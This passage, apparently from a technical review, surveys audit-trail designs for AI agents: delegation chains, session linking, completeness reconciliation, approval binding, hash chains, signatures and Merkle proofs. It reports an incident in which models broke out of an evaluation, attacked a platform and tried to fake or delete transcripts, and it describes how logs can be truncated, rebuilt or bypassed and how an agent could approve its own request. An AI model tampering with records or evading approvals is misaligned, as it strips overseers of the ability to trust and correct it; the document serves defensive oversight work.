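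Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders, so the gaps in their column may not last. Their examples, which all share one trace identifier, also show, apparently by accident, why transition records are useful. The agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar, but the user's approval, which adds that permission, is dated 10:02. At 10:01 the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, though no record shows that the agent had that permission itself. The examples illustrate a format and were probably never meant as one run, but in a real trail both discrepancies would be findings. The action record alone would reveal neither, because it lists the permission as valid.

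Two other proposals fill some of the remaining gaps. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) requires only seven fields: the time, event, delegation, user, agent, tool and a standard verb such as "read" or "share". *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so an auditor can see whether the two differ. It also records the policy version, hashes of the code and the sources the agent had read. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because providers may forbid logging it.

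A combined minimum list would have these fields:

- a record identifier and the time of the event
- the agent, its version, and the person or organisation it acts for
- the delegation it acts under, the parent delegation, the scope and the expiry
- the task, the session and the event that prompted this one
- the proposed action and the executed one, with their target and arguments, or a hash of the arguments if the originals survive elsewhere
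- the policy version, the decision and the approver
- the result, with any reference number that the outside service returned
- the recorder's identity, whether it wrote before or after the action, and the hash of the previous record

None of the four proposals contains the whole list. Records should include the scope and expiry because permissions may have changed by the time an auditor queries the authorization server. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore requires that a reviewer be able to judge a past action without querying live permissions.

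### How identifiers travel from the user to an outside service

In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture the identifiers travel with each request, and every participant copies them into its own records. Their calendar example, extended to an outside email service, works like this:

1. A user, `user-123`, gives `agent-42` a task. The user's software writes an interaction record, `int-001`, under the trace identifier `trace-abc`.
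2. The authorization server issues the agent a credential. It contains both identifiers, the chain "`user-123`, `agent-42`", the permitted scope and an expiry time.
3. The agent calls the calendar service with this credential. The service writes an action record with the same identifiers, based on the request it received and not on the agent's report.
4. The agent hands part of the task to `agent-sub-1` and writes a delegation record. The sub-agent gets a narrower credential, with its own name at the end of the chain. Nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names.
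5. The sub-agent calls the email service, which copies the trace identifier and the three-name chain into its log.
6. An auditor collects the records, groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent references to put them in order.

No central component makes these connections. They exist only if every participant passes the identifiers on.

A trace shows which request led to which, and a delegation chain shows whose authority each request was made under. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) keeps separate identifiers for the two, because one delegation can produce several traces and one trace can contain work under several delegations.

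Mishra and Sharad give an example in which an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads another document, posts a draft and writes a report. Each step has its own trace. Grouping the steps by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five. They prove that no analysis can determine the correct grouping in such cases if the log does not store the delegation, because different assignments of the same events to two delegations would leave the same log. The proof is sound, but the six-event counterexample in the main text fails because it contrasts grouping by trace with grouping by tool, which are identical for those events.

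A session identifier is not enough to link an action to the delegation behind it, because retries open new sessions, sub-agents run in their own sessions, and a single flat identifier cannot show that one delegation came from another. In Mishra and Sharad's design, a gateway issues the delegation identifier and ties it to an authenticated user. If agents could choose the identifier, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's delegation. When the delegation context is missing, the gateway writes "unknown", so a reader can distinguish a lost link from an action that nobody delegated.

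In a small test, this added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. In simulations, the events of a typical delegation split into 35 unconnected groups when the agent worked in parallel and 55 when it often retried. The researchers designed those workloads as stress tests, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such splits occur in practice. Their comparison with older grouping methods is hard to use because the text and the results table give the same figures for different methods.

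### Where the link breaks

Shared accounts are probably the most familiar reason a record can't be linked to a single agent. If two agents use the same service account, the service's log records the account but not which agent used it. Shared keys cause a similar problem. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates a method of passing permissions between agents in which one shared secret protects the permission data. Any agent that holds the secret could have produced the data, so verifying the data does not prove which agent did.

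The link to the original user can also be lost when a request passes through intermediary agents, even if every hop has a valid identity. In Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between independently built agents, each hop is a new request. If a document agent asks a research agent for help and the research agent calls a third agent, the third agent can identify only the research agent as its caller.

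*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The paper infers that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. This overstates the finding, because an organisation that can trace actions in most but not all of its environments would also fall outside the 28%.

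Organisations sometimes drop the identifiers on purpose. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that a full delegation chain reveals earlier participants and the shape of the workflow to an outside service. They suggest replacing the chain at the organisation's boundary with an opaque identifier that only the originating side can interpret. This protects privacy, but an outside auditor then needs the operator's help to trace the action back to a person.

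Some services keep no compatible record. The best fallback is then the service's own reference number, such as a bank's payment reference, if the recorder copied it. *ExecWeave* (2026), which connects agent logs with operating-system events, treats an exact shared request identifier as proof that two records concern the same request, and anything else as a weaker match. Without a reference number, an auditor has to match payments by time and amount, which fails when an agent makes two similar payments in the same minute.

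An identifier is also easy to copy into a false record. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore have the receiving agent store a hash of the requesting agent's record of the request. If the requester later edits that record, the hash no longer matches. When the two agents belong to different organisations, each holds some evidence that could expose changes to the other's records. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) takes a similar approach. Each agent signs its part, each task has a cryptographic link to the previous one, and a third-party auditor can check the full trace when the work is done.

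### One task over three sessions and two agents

Suppose an employee asks the document agent on Monday to prepare a price report and email it to a client. The document agent hands the price check to a research agent, which queries an outside database. On Tuesday the document agent starts a new session, gets approval and sends the email. Every record below also has the same task identifier.

| Record | Session | Actor | Delegation | Prompted by | Event |
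|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Employee | D1 | None | Asks for the report |
| 2 | Monday | Document agent | D1 | 1 | Reads the client's file |
| 3 | Monday | Document agent | D1, creating D2 | 2 | Delegates the price check, with database access only |
| 4 | Price check | Research agent | D2, child of D1 | 3 | Queries the outside database |
| 5 | Price check | Research agent | D2 | 4 | Returns the prices |
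| 6 | Tuesday | Employee | D1 | 5 | Approves the finished email |
| 7 | Tuesday | Document agent | D1 | 6 | Sends the email |

An auditor can follow the "prompted by" column from record 7 back to the employee's request. The delegation column shows that the research agent never had permission to send email. If the research agent had used the document agent's database account, the database's own log would attribute record 4 to the wrong agent. If the recorders had dropped the task identifier and the references between sessions, the auditor would have three separate logs and could only guess from the timestamps that they belonged together.

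Records that follow the Agent Audit Trail draft would lack some of these links. The draft's parent reference only points to records in the same session. A delegation entry names the other agent and contains a hash of the task description, but it has no field for the other agent's session. The draft requires a reference to the child session when an agent splits into parallel paths, but doesn't define a field for it. It also has no field to link Tuesday's session to Monday's, because resuming a task is not a delegation.

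### Whether a whole session could vanish

Under Sharif's rules, the first record of every session has an empty parent reference and an empty previous hash, so a verifier checks each session by itself. This makes it easy to test what happens in the example if the operator deletes one session.

If the price-check session is missing, the other two still pass every check, but Monday's log records a delegation to the research agent, so an auditor who looks for the matching session will not find it. If Tuesday's session is missing instead, nothing in the remaining logs reveals the gap. They describe a task that stopped after the price check and contain no record of the email to the client.

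The operator could also remove only the end of a session. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that a valid hash chain stays valid if its last entries are removed. Sharif recommends, but does not require, a closing record and a count of the entries in it. Even then, whoever controls the log could write a new closing record for the shortened version.

Parent references between sessions would only partly help to detect deletions. If each session had to name the session it continued and include that session's final hash, a later session would expose the deletion of an earlier one. But the references would not expose the deletion of a session that no other session had continued yet, and many tasks have no later session.

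A single chain for all tasks is better. *aiAuthZ* (2026) numbers every decision in one continuous chain, so deleting a session from the middle leaves a gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues get a similar result by grouping events into batches, each of which includes the previous batch's hash. The newest entries are still easy to remove, and an operator with full control can rebuild the whole chain.

To detect deleted sessions, an outside party needs to hold a record of them. A count of sessions would be weak evidence, because an operator could delete one session and add an empty one to restore the total. If the count were registered only at the end of the day, the operator could also delete sessions before then. Registering each session's identifier before the agent starts work and its final hash when it stops would provide much stronger evidence. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require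 Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes this kind of design for research experiments, in which a server signs the start and end of each session. If the server belongs to someone other than the operator and keeps a copy of what it signs, a deleted session leaves a registration with no matching log.

Log entries can be removed without detection until someone registers them outside the log. *CATP* (2026) tested this with a log of 600 entries and an outside checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint revealed the removal when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550. The log's own check passed both times. A session that the operator never registers would show up only in records kept by the other parties involved.

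CloudTrail, the service that logs activity in Amazon Web Services accounts, already uses a similar method. Every hour it delivers a signed digest of that hour's log files, even if there was no activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. A digest's reference to the previous one is empty only when somebody has started or restarted the validation feature. An auditor can therefore ask the customer to explain an empty reference, whereas in Sharif's format every session begins with one. The hourly digests also let an auditor distinguish an hour without activity from a missing log, as AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains. An equivalent for agents would be an hourly signed list of the sessions opened, issued even when there were none. Amazon holds the signing key, so the digests protect against tampering by the customer but not by Amazon.

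### Recovering attribution when the logs are gone

Sometimes the agents' final text is the only record left, for example after someone pastes it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can still tell which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. An auditor with all the keys moves a window along the text, scores the words in the window against each key, and looks for the points where the best-matching key changes.

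With four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted for the purpose, attributed 74.4% to 84.2% correctly. Language models given only the text attributed less than 33% correctly.

*Auditable Agents* reports these results next to a much lower figure of about 21% to 24% for transcripts without agent names. The lower figure comes from a different test, in which a model has to name the agent responsible for a failed task. The model was right in 33% to 54% of cases with the names present, depending on the procedure, and in 0% to 4% without them. The hidden signals raised this to between 21.5% and 24.5%, recovering roughly half of the accuracy lost by removing the names. Even with a complete transcript, the model often named the wrong agent.

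This is useful as a last resort, but it cannot replace recording. The operator has to install the keys before the agents write anything, and the method assumes that the agents are honest. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test deliberate removal or forgery. The text also can't show whether somebody approved an action or which permissions were in force, and a bank transfer or a deleted file leaves no text to analyse. Nian and colleagues accept that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace, and that signing an old record protects it only after the signing.

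## Testing whether the record is complete

Hashes and signatures protect only what the recorder wrote, so an intact log can still omit an action. If an agent sends three emails and its harness logs only two, the auditor needs another record of the same activity to find the missing email. Doğru (2026) argues in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* that this record has to come from a party other than the one that wrote the log.

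To test occurrence, financial auditors start from an entry in the books and look for outside evidence that the event happened. To test completeness, they start from outside evidence, such as a supplier's statement, and look for the entry. For the email agent, tracing each log entry to a delivery at the mail gateway exposes invented emails, and tracing each delivery back to the log exposes omitted ones. An auditor who works only from the log could match every entry and still miss the third email. This is an easy mistake because the log is what the operator hands over.

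### What an auditable claim must specify

Operators tend to make claims about everything an agent does, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao argues that nobody can check this sentence as it stands. A claim is auditable, on Zhao's definition, when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
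- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The definition adapts what accountants ask before accepting an assurance engagement under the international standard ISAE 3000, which is whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition, and a reviewer can determine this without reading any logs.

Zhao rewrites the email claim to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. This claim is narrower than the original public sentence, since it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents sent to one recipient. An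 unapproved email with no attachment would make the public sentence false but would not affect the claim, so a verdict is meaningful only alongside the exact wording it applies to.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues had already used an undecidable verdict for single actions. A claim about a whole month also requires evidence that none of that month's records are missing.

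Zhao applies the method to six common claims, four of which concern what an agent did and whether the record of it is complete.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged" | The agent's log, reconciled in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission" | A user-approved grant that covers each action and its arguments and was valid when the action ran | What the approver understood |
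| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force, applied to the evidence in the two rows above | Rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Keys and a checkpoint held by another party, plus a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |

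### The March emails

Zhao invented the email case and its records for teaching. No agent ran, so the case illustrates the reasoning but provides no measurements. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration only | March claim undecidable |
| B | Email `tx-19`: the agent's log, the grant log and the gateway's log match | This email complied |
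| C | Email `tx-23`: a confirmation in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | Violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | Email `tx-31`: no grant in the agent's log, and the grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

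The configuration in state A shows that the agent could email any domain, although its task involved a single outside lawyer, and that someone had set up an approval step. It contains no record of what the agent sent.

In state B, the authorization server logged an employee's approval on 4 March at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway computed the attachment's hash itself, and the hash and recipient matched the grant. Supporting the March claim requires a matching grant for every other delivery as well.

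Two days later, the agent sent email `tx-23` to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window. The gateway delivered it, but the authorization server had no grant for it. The confirmation shows only that the chat software logged a click under the employee's account. The verdict is that the email violated P-7. This does not establish who is responsible, and the employee may well have wanted to send the email.

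That verdict depends on the grant log being complete for the whole period in which the server could have issued a grant for the email. In State D, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the server's log, and the grant for `tx-31` may have been in it, so the lack of a visible grant does not show that the email was a violation. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Since P-7 allows approval in advance, later emails without a visible grant might also have been approved during the lost hour. The auditor could not call such an email a violation unless it was sent after any grants from that hour would have expired.

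The agent may have sent the fourth email in state E by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway logs the account but not the software that used it. If the gateway had recorded the software and the sender turned out to be the agent, the missing grant would make the email a second violation.

### Why one exception is enough but a clean log is not

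Zhao's proofs use a simple model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

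The main lemma is that if two worlds left the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule has the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict. That verdict can't be "supported", because the claim is false in one world, or "contradicted", because it is true in the other.

For example, suppose an agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants, and logs them. In a second case, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor can't settle the claim by studying it. If the gateway recorded c as this agent's email, the auditor can use that record to tell the two cases apart.

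A single violation is enough to contradict a claim that an agent sent emails only when it had a grant to do so. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log has no grant for it, the violation happened regardless of what other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires ruling out unrecorded violations too, so an auditor who finds 1,000 compliant emails still needs evidence that the agent didn't send a 1,001st without a grant.

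Three corollaries follow:

- **Coverage.** Suppose a violating action could always have taken place without changing the independent records. Then no sound rule ever returns "supported". To prove this, take any world where the claim is true and add a violation that the audited party leaves out. The records stay the same and the claim is now false, so the lemma applies.
- **Authorisation.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action along with its details, and for some action the independent records do not show this approval. Then no sound rule returns "supported", because another world with the same records exists in which nobody approved the action.
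- **Integrity.** Under the same condition as the coverage corollary, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints over the audited party's own entries cannot justify "supported". An omitted action changes neither the entries nor the checkpoint, so both still verify.

The authorisation proof depends on the model's assumption that the audited party can log an approval nobody gave, even though it can't invent an action. If the model also treated logged approvals as truthful, a click in the chat window would be enough to prove approval, and the corollary would fail.

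A claim can meet all three of the corollaries' requirements for support and still be false if, for example, an action can reach the outside world without passing through the gateway.

### Approval of an action's exact details

A recorded approval is of little use unless it identifies what the person approved. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft since taken up by an IETF working group, hold that a confirmation in an agent's own interface does not amount to authorisation, and that the agent must tie it to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server can send a request to the user's phone, so the user can approve or refuse without giving the agent any credentials. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for this is not well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

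Their minimum list of audit fields would not settle the March claim, though, because it includes the action requested and the authorisation decision but not arguments such as the recipient. A log could contain every field on the list and still show only that the server allowed the agent to send an email. The same draft does describe a short-lived transaction token, which a service can tie to details such as an amount so that nobody can reuse it for a different amount. Zhao proposes binding approvals to their exact arguments in a similar way and adding those arguments to the audit fields.

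Agent software often fails to make this connection. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether frameworks tie an approval to the arguments of the action that later runs. Of the eight measurable cases, three passed, one passed partly and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed since the approval. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments the saved conversation contains when the run resumes, so anyone who can edit it can replace the approved recipient. The approval and the delivery would then both be genuine, and only comparing their details would reveal the switch. P-7 allows this comparison because the grant and the gateway each have the recipient and the hash.

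The person also has to see the right details before approving. The frameworks with structured arguments leave the display of those details to the company that builds the agent. A clear display cannot prove that the approver read it, and Zhao warns that asking people to confirm every action may make them approve out of habit. Zhao therefore prefers a single approval for a limited batch of actions, and an auditor can still check each action against that approval.

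*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a stricter approval for cases where circumstances may change. It can be used only once and lapses if the target, value or relevant state changes. If someone approves payment of an invoice and the firm then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment. The system also marks the approval as used just before the payment goes out, which stops a retry from paying twice. P-7 has no such limit, so as Zhao words it, one grant could cover ten copies of the same attachment sent to the same recipient. That may be acceptable for a report, but a payment policy worded the same way would let an agent pay an approved invoice ten times.

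### When the model's assumptions fail

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is fairly safe for entries that incriminate it. In state C, the evidence that the agent, rather than a person using the same account, sent `tx-23` is the agent's own entry, and an operator has little reason to forge an admission. The assumption is less safe for entries that help the operator, such as one stating that the agent checked a document before sending it. Tracing log entries to the gateway's records would expose an invented email, but a document check may leave no record outside the log, so an invented one could go undetected.

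Independent writers aren't always accurate either, since they can lose logs, as in state D, and their clocks can drift. The model also treats any approval from a signed-in account as the account holder's own. An agent that controls an employee's browser might be able to approve its own request, and the authorization server would log the approval under the employee's name. Sending the request to a separate device, as Kasselman and colleagues suggest, makes this harder.

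Vendors and designers are more likely to take for granted that nothing bypasses the gateway than to take any other assumption for granted. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its audit records as "complete by construction", because the system creates one for every decision it makes. But the records cover only actions that reach the system for a decision. Even if the operator blocks all other routes, the auditor needs evidence that the block was in place throughout the period.

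Whether an action counts as a bypass also depends on the claim's scope. If the document agent uploads a file to a website, the March claim can still be true, because it covers only emails. An operator could obtain a "supported" verdict for a well-guarded channel while the agent sends the same files through another one. A claim covering all external transmissions would prevent this, but testing it would require a counterpart record for every channel.

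### What remains when one firm runs the gateway

Zhao's independent writers belong to the same firm as the agent. For a client who distrusts the whole firm, all three logs therefore come from the audited party, and by the coverage corollary they can never support the March claim. The missing grant is still strong evidence against the claim in practice, because a firm has little reason to delete an approval that would clear it. But the proof that one exception is enough to refute the claim no longer applies, since the firm could have altered the grant log.

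Doğru, whose company develops a database access gateway, reaches a similar conclusion about comparing a gateway's signed receipts with the database's own activity counters. The same party often runs both systems and can suppress the counters. If a counter falls during the period, the whole comparison fails, so a reset produces an error instead of a clean report. The operator also cannot quietly withdraw a result after registering it in a log run by another party. Neither safeguard helps against an operator who controls both systems and never registers anything.

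An outside record helps, but how much depends on what it covers. A bank statement lists every payment from an account, so an auditor who gets it directly from the bank can test completeness for that account. Email is harder to test because the auditor learns who the recipients are mainly from the firm's own logs. Asking those recipients what they received works well for testing whether logged emails arrived, and it may turn up extra emails to them, but it will not find an unlogged email to someone who doesn't appear in the logs. If an outside provider delivers all the firm's email, the provider's delivery log is closer to a bank statement.

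### Comparing two imperfect records

Doğru's draft specifies how to do a two-way comparison when neither record is assumed complete. Every item gets one of five outcomes. The example here applies them to the March emails, using the agent's log in place of the receipts and the gateway in place of the database.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Matched | The gateway delivered an email that the agent's log contains |
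| Observed without receipt | The gateway delivered a fourth email that the log does not contain |
| Receipted without observation | The log contains an email that the gateway never delivered |
| Excluded | A rule fixed in advance removed automatic out-of-office replies |
| Indeterminate | The gateway dates the delivery 31 March, but the log dates it 1 April |

The draft applies the last outcome to clock differences because of an error in Doğru's own tool, which compared timestamps from two clocks and found a receipt dated three seconds before a two-hour period began. The tool excluded the receipt, reported that the matching database activity had no receipt, and warned of a bypass that had not happened. After the first fix, it made the opposite error. When a reviewer supplied a receipt from the previous day, the tool offered the clock boundary as an explanation for a 23-hour gap. The current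 rules require the operator to state how far apart the clocks may be. If the operator has not done so, a receipt outside the period leaves the item indeterminate. The tool no longer offers the boundary as the explanation for a gap longer than the period, though the draft leaves that choice to each implementation.

Simple totals would be misleading because one database request can produce several operations. The procedure therefore matches activity to receipts by table, so a single receipt for a customer table can match any number of queries to that table. A comparison with no exceptions shows that each observed activity has a receipt naming the same table, but some queries may not have their own receipts. Early versions of the tool called such a result "covered", but Doğru dropped the word after a reviewer objected.

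The operator also writes the rules that decide what counts as a match and what to exclude. A rule that hides the activity an auditor is looking for passes verification just as a rule that removes routine housekeeping does. To address this, Doğru requires the result to include the number of excluded items, the rule that excluded each one and a hash of the full set of rules. An auditor still has to judge whether the exclusions were reasonable.

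An item can lack a receipt because of a bypass, a failed log store or a mismatch in what the two systems count. A missing receipt therefore does not prove wrongdoing, and the draft forbids calling it a breach. So far the procedure has only one implementation, which has been running at one site since July 2026.

### Stating what a record covers

Evidence can also become incomplete when an auditor or a tool collects it. Ghanem and Al-Bander report figures from a company that records hashes of public web pages. The company had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 addresses in its register because it might have read only part of each page. Of these, 74 returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its tool would read, and the other eight passed that limit after decompression. If a page was cut off, its hash is still correct for the bytes the tool read and can be signed and witnessed, but it is evidence only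 about that part of the page.

Comparing sizes is a poor substitute for comparing contents. In the same data, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between readings had the same number of bytes as before, so a check on length alone would have missed almost every change.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every record that a conclusion depends on to have a scope statement with three fields: whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was excluded and why. They keep this statement separate from their grade for tampering, since a record can be complete but altered, or authentic but incomplete. A record without a declared scope may be used to support conclusions only about what was observed. For the March emails, the gateway team would state whether its export finished or stopped at a row limit, which accounts and dates it covered, and which messages it left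 out. Without that statement, an auditor cannot tell whether the final week was quiet or the export broke off on the 24th.

*The Coverage Attestation Profile (CAP-1)* (Hillier, 2026) turns this idea into a format that software can check. Hillier works for the company behind the web-page figures. The format requires an entry for each unexamined item, with a reason from a fixed list of eight, such as "failed", "out of scope" or "disabled by policy". A bare total of unexamined items is not acceptable, because it would not distinguish deliberate exclusions from tool crashes. The producer must also state the basis for the total number of items, which may be an outside catalogue, a direct count or only the producer's word. If any item failed or was unavailable, the producer cannot describe the examination as complete.

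Hillier accepts that a document can meet every rule and still be entirely false. For that reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander have a third party recompute the exclusions from the stated population. In the email case, the third party must get the list of accounts and dates from a source other than the export.

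## Detecting records changed after they were written

Comparing two records works only if the auditor receives both unaltered. An operator that can edit both its agent log and its gateway log after an incident can make them agree. Agents may tamper with records too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence.

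Cryptography can't prevent such edits. It can make them detectable, provided that somebody outside the operator's control holds part of the evidence.

### A chain of four records

In a hash chain, every record contains the hash of the record before it. Sharif gives the formula in the Agent Audit Trail draft:

`prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))`

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function whose 32-byte output is 64 characters long when written in hex. JCS is a set of rules for writing out a record's fields in only one way. Without it, two programs could list the same fields in different orders and compute different hashes for the same record. Repeated field names cause a similar problem. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, another draft format for agent records, warns that permissive software silently keeps only the last of two fields with the same name. The signer and the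 verifier can then hash different data without noticing, so Msebenzi requires verifiers to reject such records.

Suppose a log has four records, which show an agent starting a session, emailing a contract to a journalist, receiving a delivery confirmation and ending the session. For each record, the table shows the hash stored in it, followed by the record's own hash, which a verifier computes. The hashes are invented and shortened to two characters.

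| Record | Original log | Record 2 edited | Later hashes recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Session starts | none, `3f` | none, `3f` | none, `3f` |
| 2. Email sent | `3f`, `91` | `3f`, `5d` | `3f`, `5d` |
| 3. Delivery confirmed | `91`, `c4` | `91`, `c4` | `5d`, `e2` |
| 4. Session ends | `c4`, `08` | `c4`, `08` | `e2`, `7a` |

Someone changes the recipient in record 2 from the journalist to the firm's lawyer. The record's hash changes from `91` to `5d`, but record 3 still contains `91`, so the check fails at record 3.

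The editor can repair this by writing `5d` into record 3. That changes record 3's hash to `e2`, which the editor writes into record 4. Every link now matches, so the check passes. A computer can do this quickly even for a long log. *hark*, an open-source tool for recording agent runs, verifies a log of 100,000 events in 276 milliseconds, and rebuilding one should take roughly as long.

The rewritten log's final hash is `7a` instead of `08`. A client who had noted a minimal checkpoint on the day ("four records, `08`") could expose the rewrite without having seen any of the records.

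### What signatures add

Anyone who can write to an unsigned log can rebuild its chain. If the recorder signs every record, only someone with its private key can rebuild the chain. An intruder who edits record 2 would need new signatures on records 2, 3 and 4, because all three have changed.

The key holder can sign altered records again, and *hark*'s documentation concludes that a chain signed by the operator "proves nothing against the operator". *hark* therefore reports the signature check and the outside checkpoint on separate lines.

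Signatures constrain the operator once an outsider has a signed copy. If a client receives a signed record on Monday and the operator presents a different signed version on Friday, the client can show both versions. The operator can't plausibly claim that the client forged the first one unless it also claims that someone stole its signing key.

An older method protects past entries even from an intruder who takes over the recorder and its current key. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed it for machines that an attacker might eventually capture. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains how the machine uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds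 the key for entry 501, but can't run the hash backwards to recover the earlier keys. A separate trusted machine has the first key, from which it can derive all the others and check the log.

This method works only if the logging machine erases its keys. An operator that secretly kept the first key could recompute every code, so the method protects an honest operator's earlier entries from a later intruder but doesn't protect the log from a dishonest operator. Schneier and Kelsey recognised that no method can protect entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it writes.

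### Merkle trees and short proofs

To check a chain, an auditor needs every record in it, which is slow for a long log and discloses the whole log to someone who may need only one entry. A Merkle tree solves both problems by combining hashes in pairs.

For the four-record log, the recorder hashes each record to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Finally, it hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, a single hash that depends on all four records. The checkpoint contains this root.

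An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. To prove that record 2 is there, the operator supplies the record, h1 and h34. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with h1 to get h12, combines that with h34, and compares the outcome with the root in the checkpoint. If record 2 had been edited, the roots would not match. The auditor receives only hashes for the other three records, not their contents.

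Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. At the 512 bytes per record that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their Agent Flight Recorder, the log would take up about 537 megabytes. In *hark*'s published benchmark, the proof for one event was 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose an auditor saved a checkpoint with root h12 when the log had two records. The operator later presents the root of the four-record log and supplies h34, the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor combines the saved h12 with h34 and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had edited record 2 in the meantime, the new root would depend on a different h12, and the comparison would fail. For logs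 of other lengths, the proof takes a few more hashes, but doubling the log's length adds only about one.

Crosby and Wallach developed this approach in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) for logs whose keeper nobody trusts. Whenever an auditor asks, the keeper must prove that individual events are still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. Their system handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, the 2009 system needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

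Certificate Transparency later used the same kind of tree in its public logs of certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The logs now cover billions of certificates, and site owners can search them for any issued in their name without permission.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer of protection detects by tampering with a 10,000-record log at ten positions. With a hash chain alone, the verifier detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last record because no later record contained that record's hash. With a Merkle tree over every 100 records, it detected every edit and deletion. However, the tampering must have left the later hashes and the stored roots unchanged, or the chain would have detected nothing. The test therefore measured protection against someone who changes records without recomputing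 the hashes and roots. An operator that rebuilt the chain and the trees would pass verification unless somebody outside had the old roots.

### Different histories for different readers

An operator can also show different versions of a log to different readers, which cryptographers call equivocation, or a split view. Suppose the firm from the March example shows its client a signed log with three emails and shows a regulator a signed log with four. Each reader can verify every link and signature and confirm that today's log extends yesterday's, but neither can discover alone that the other has a different history.

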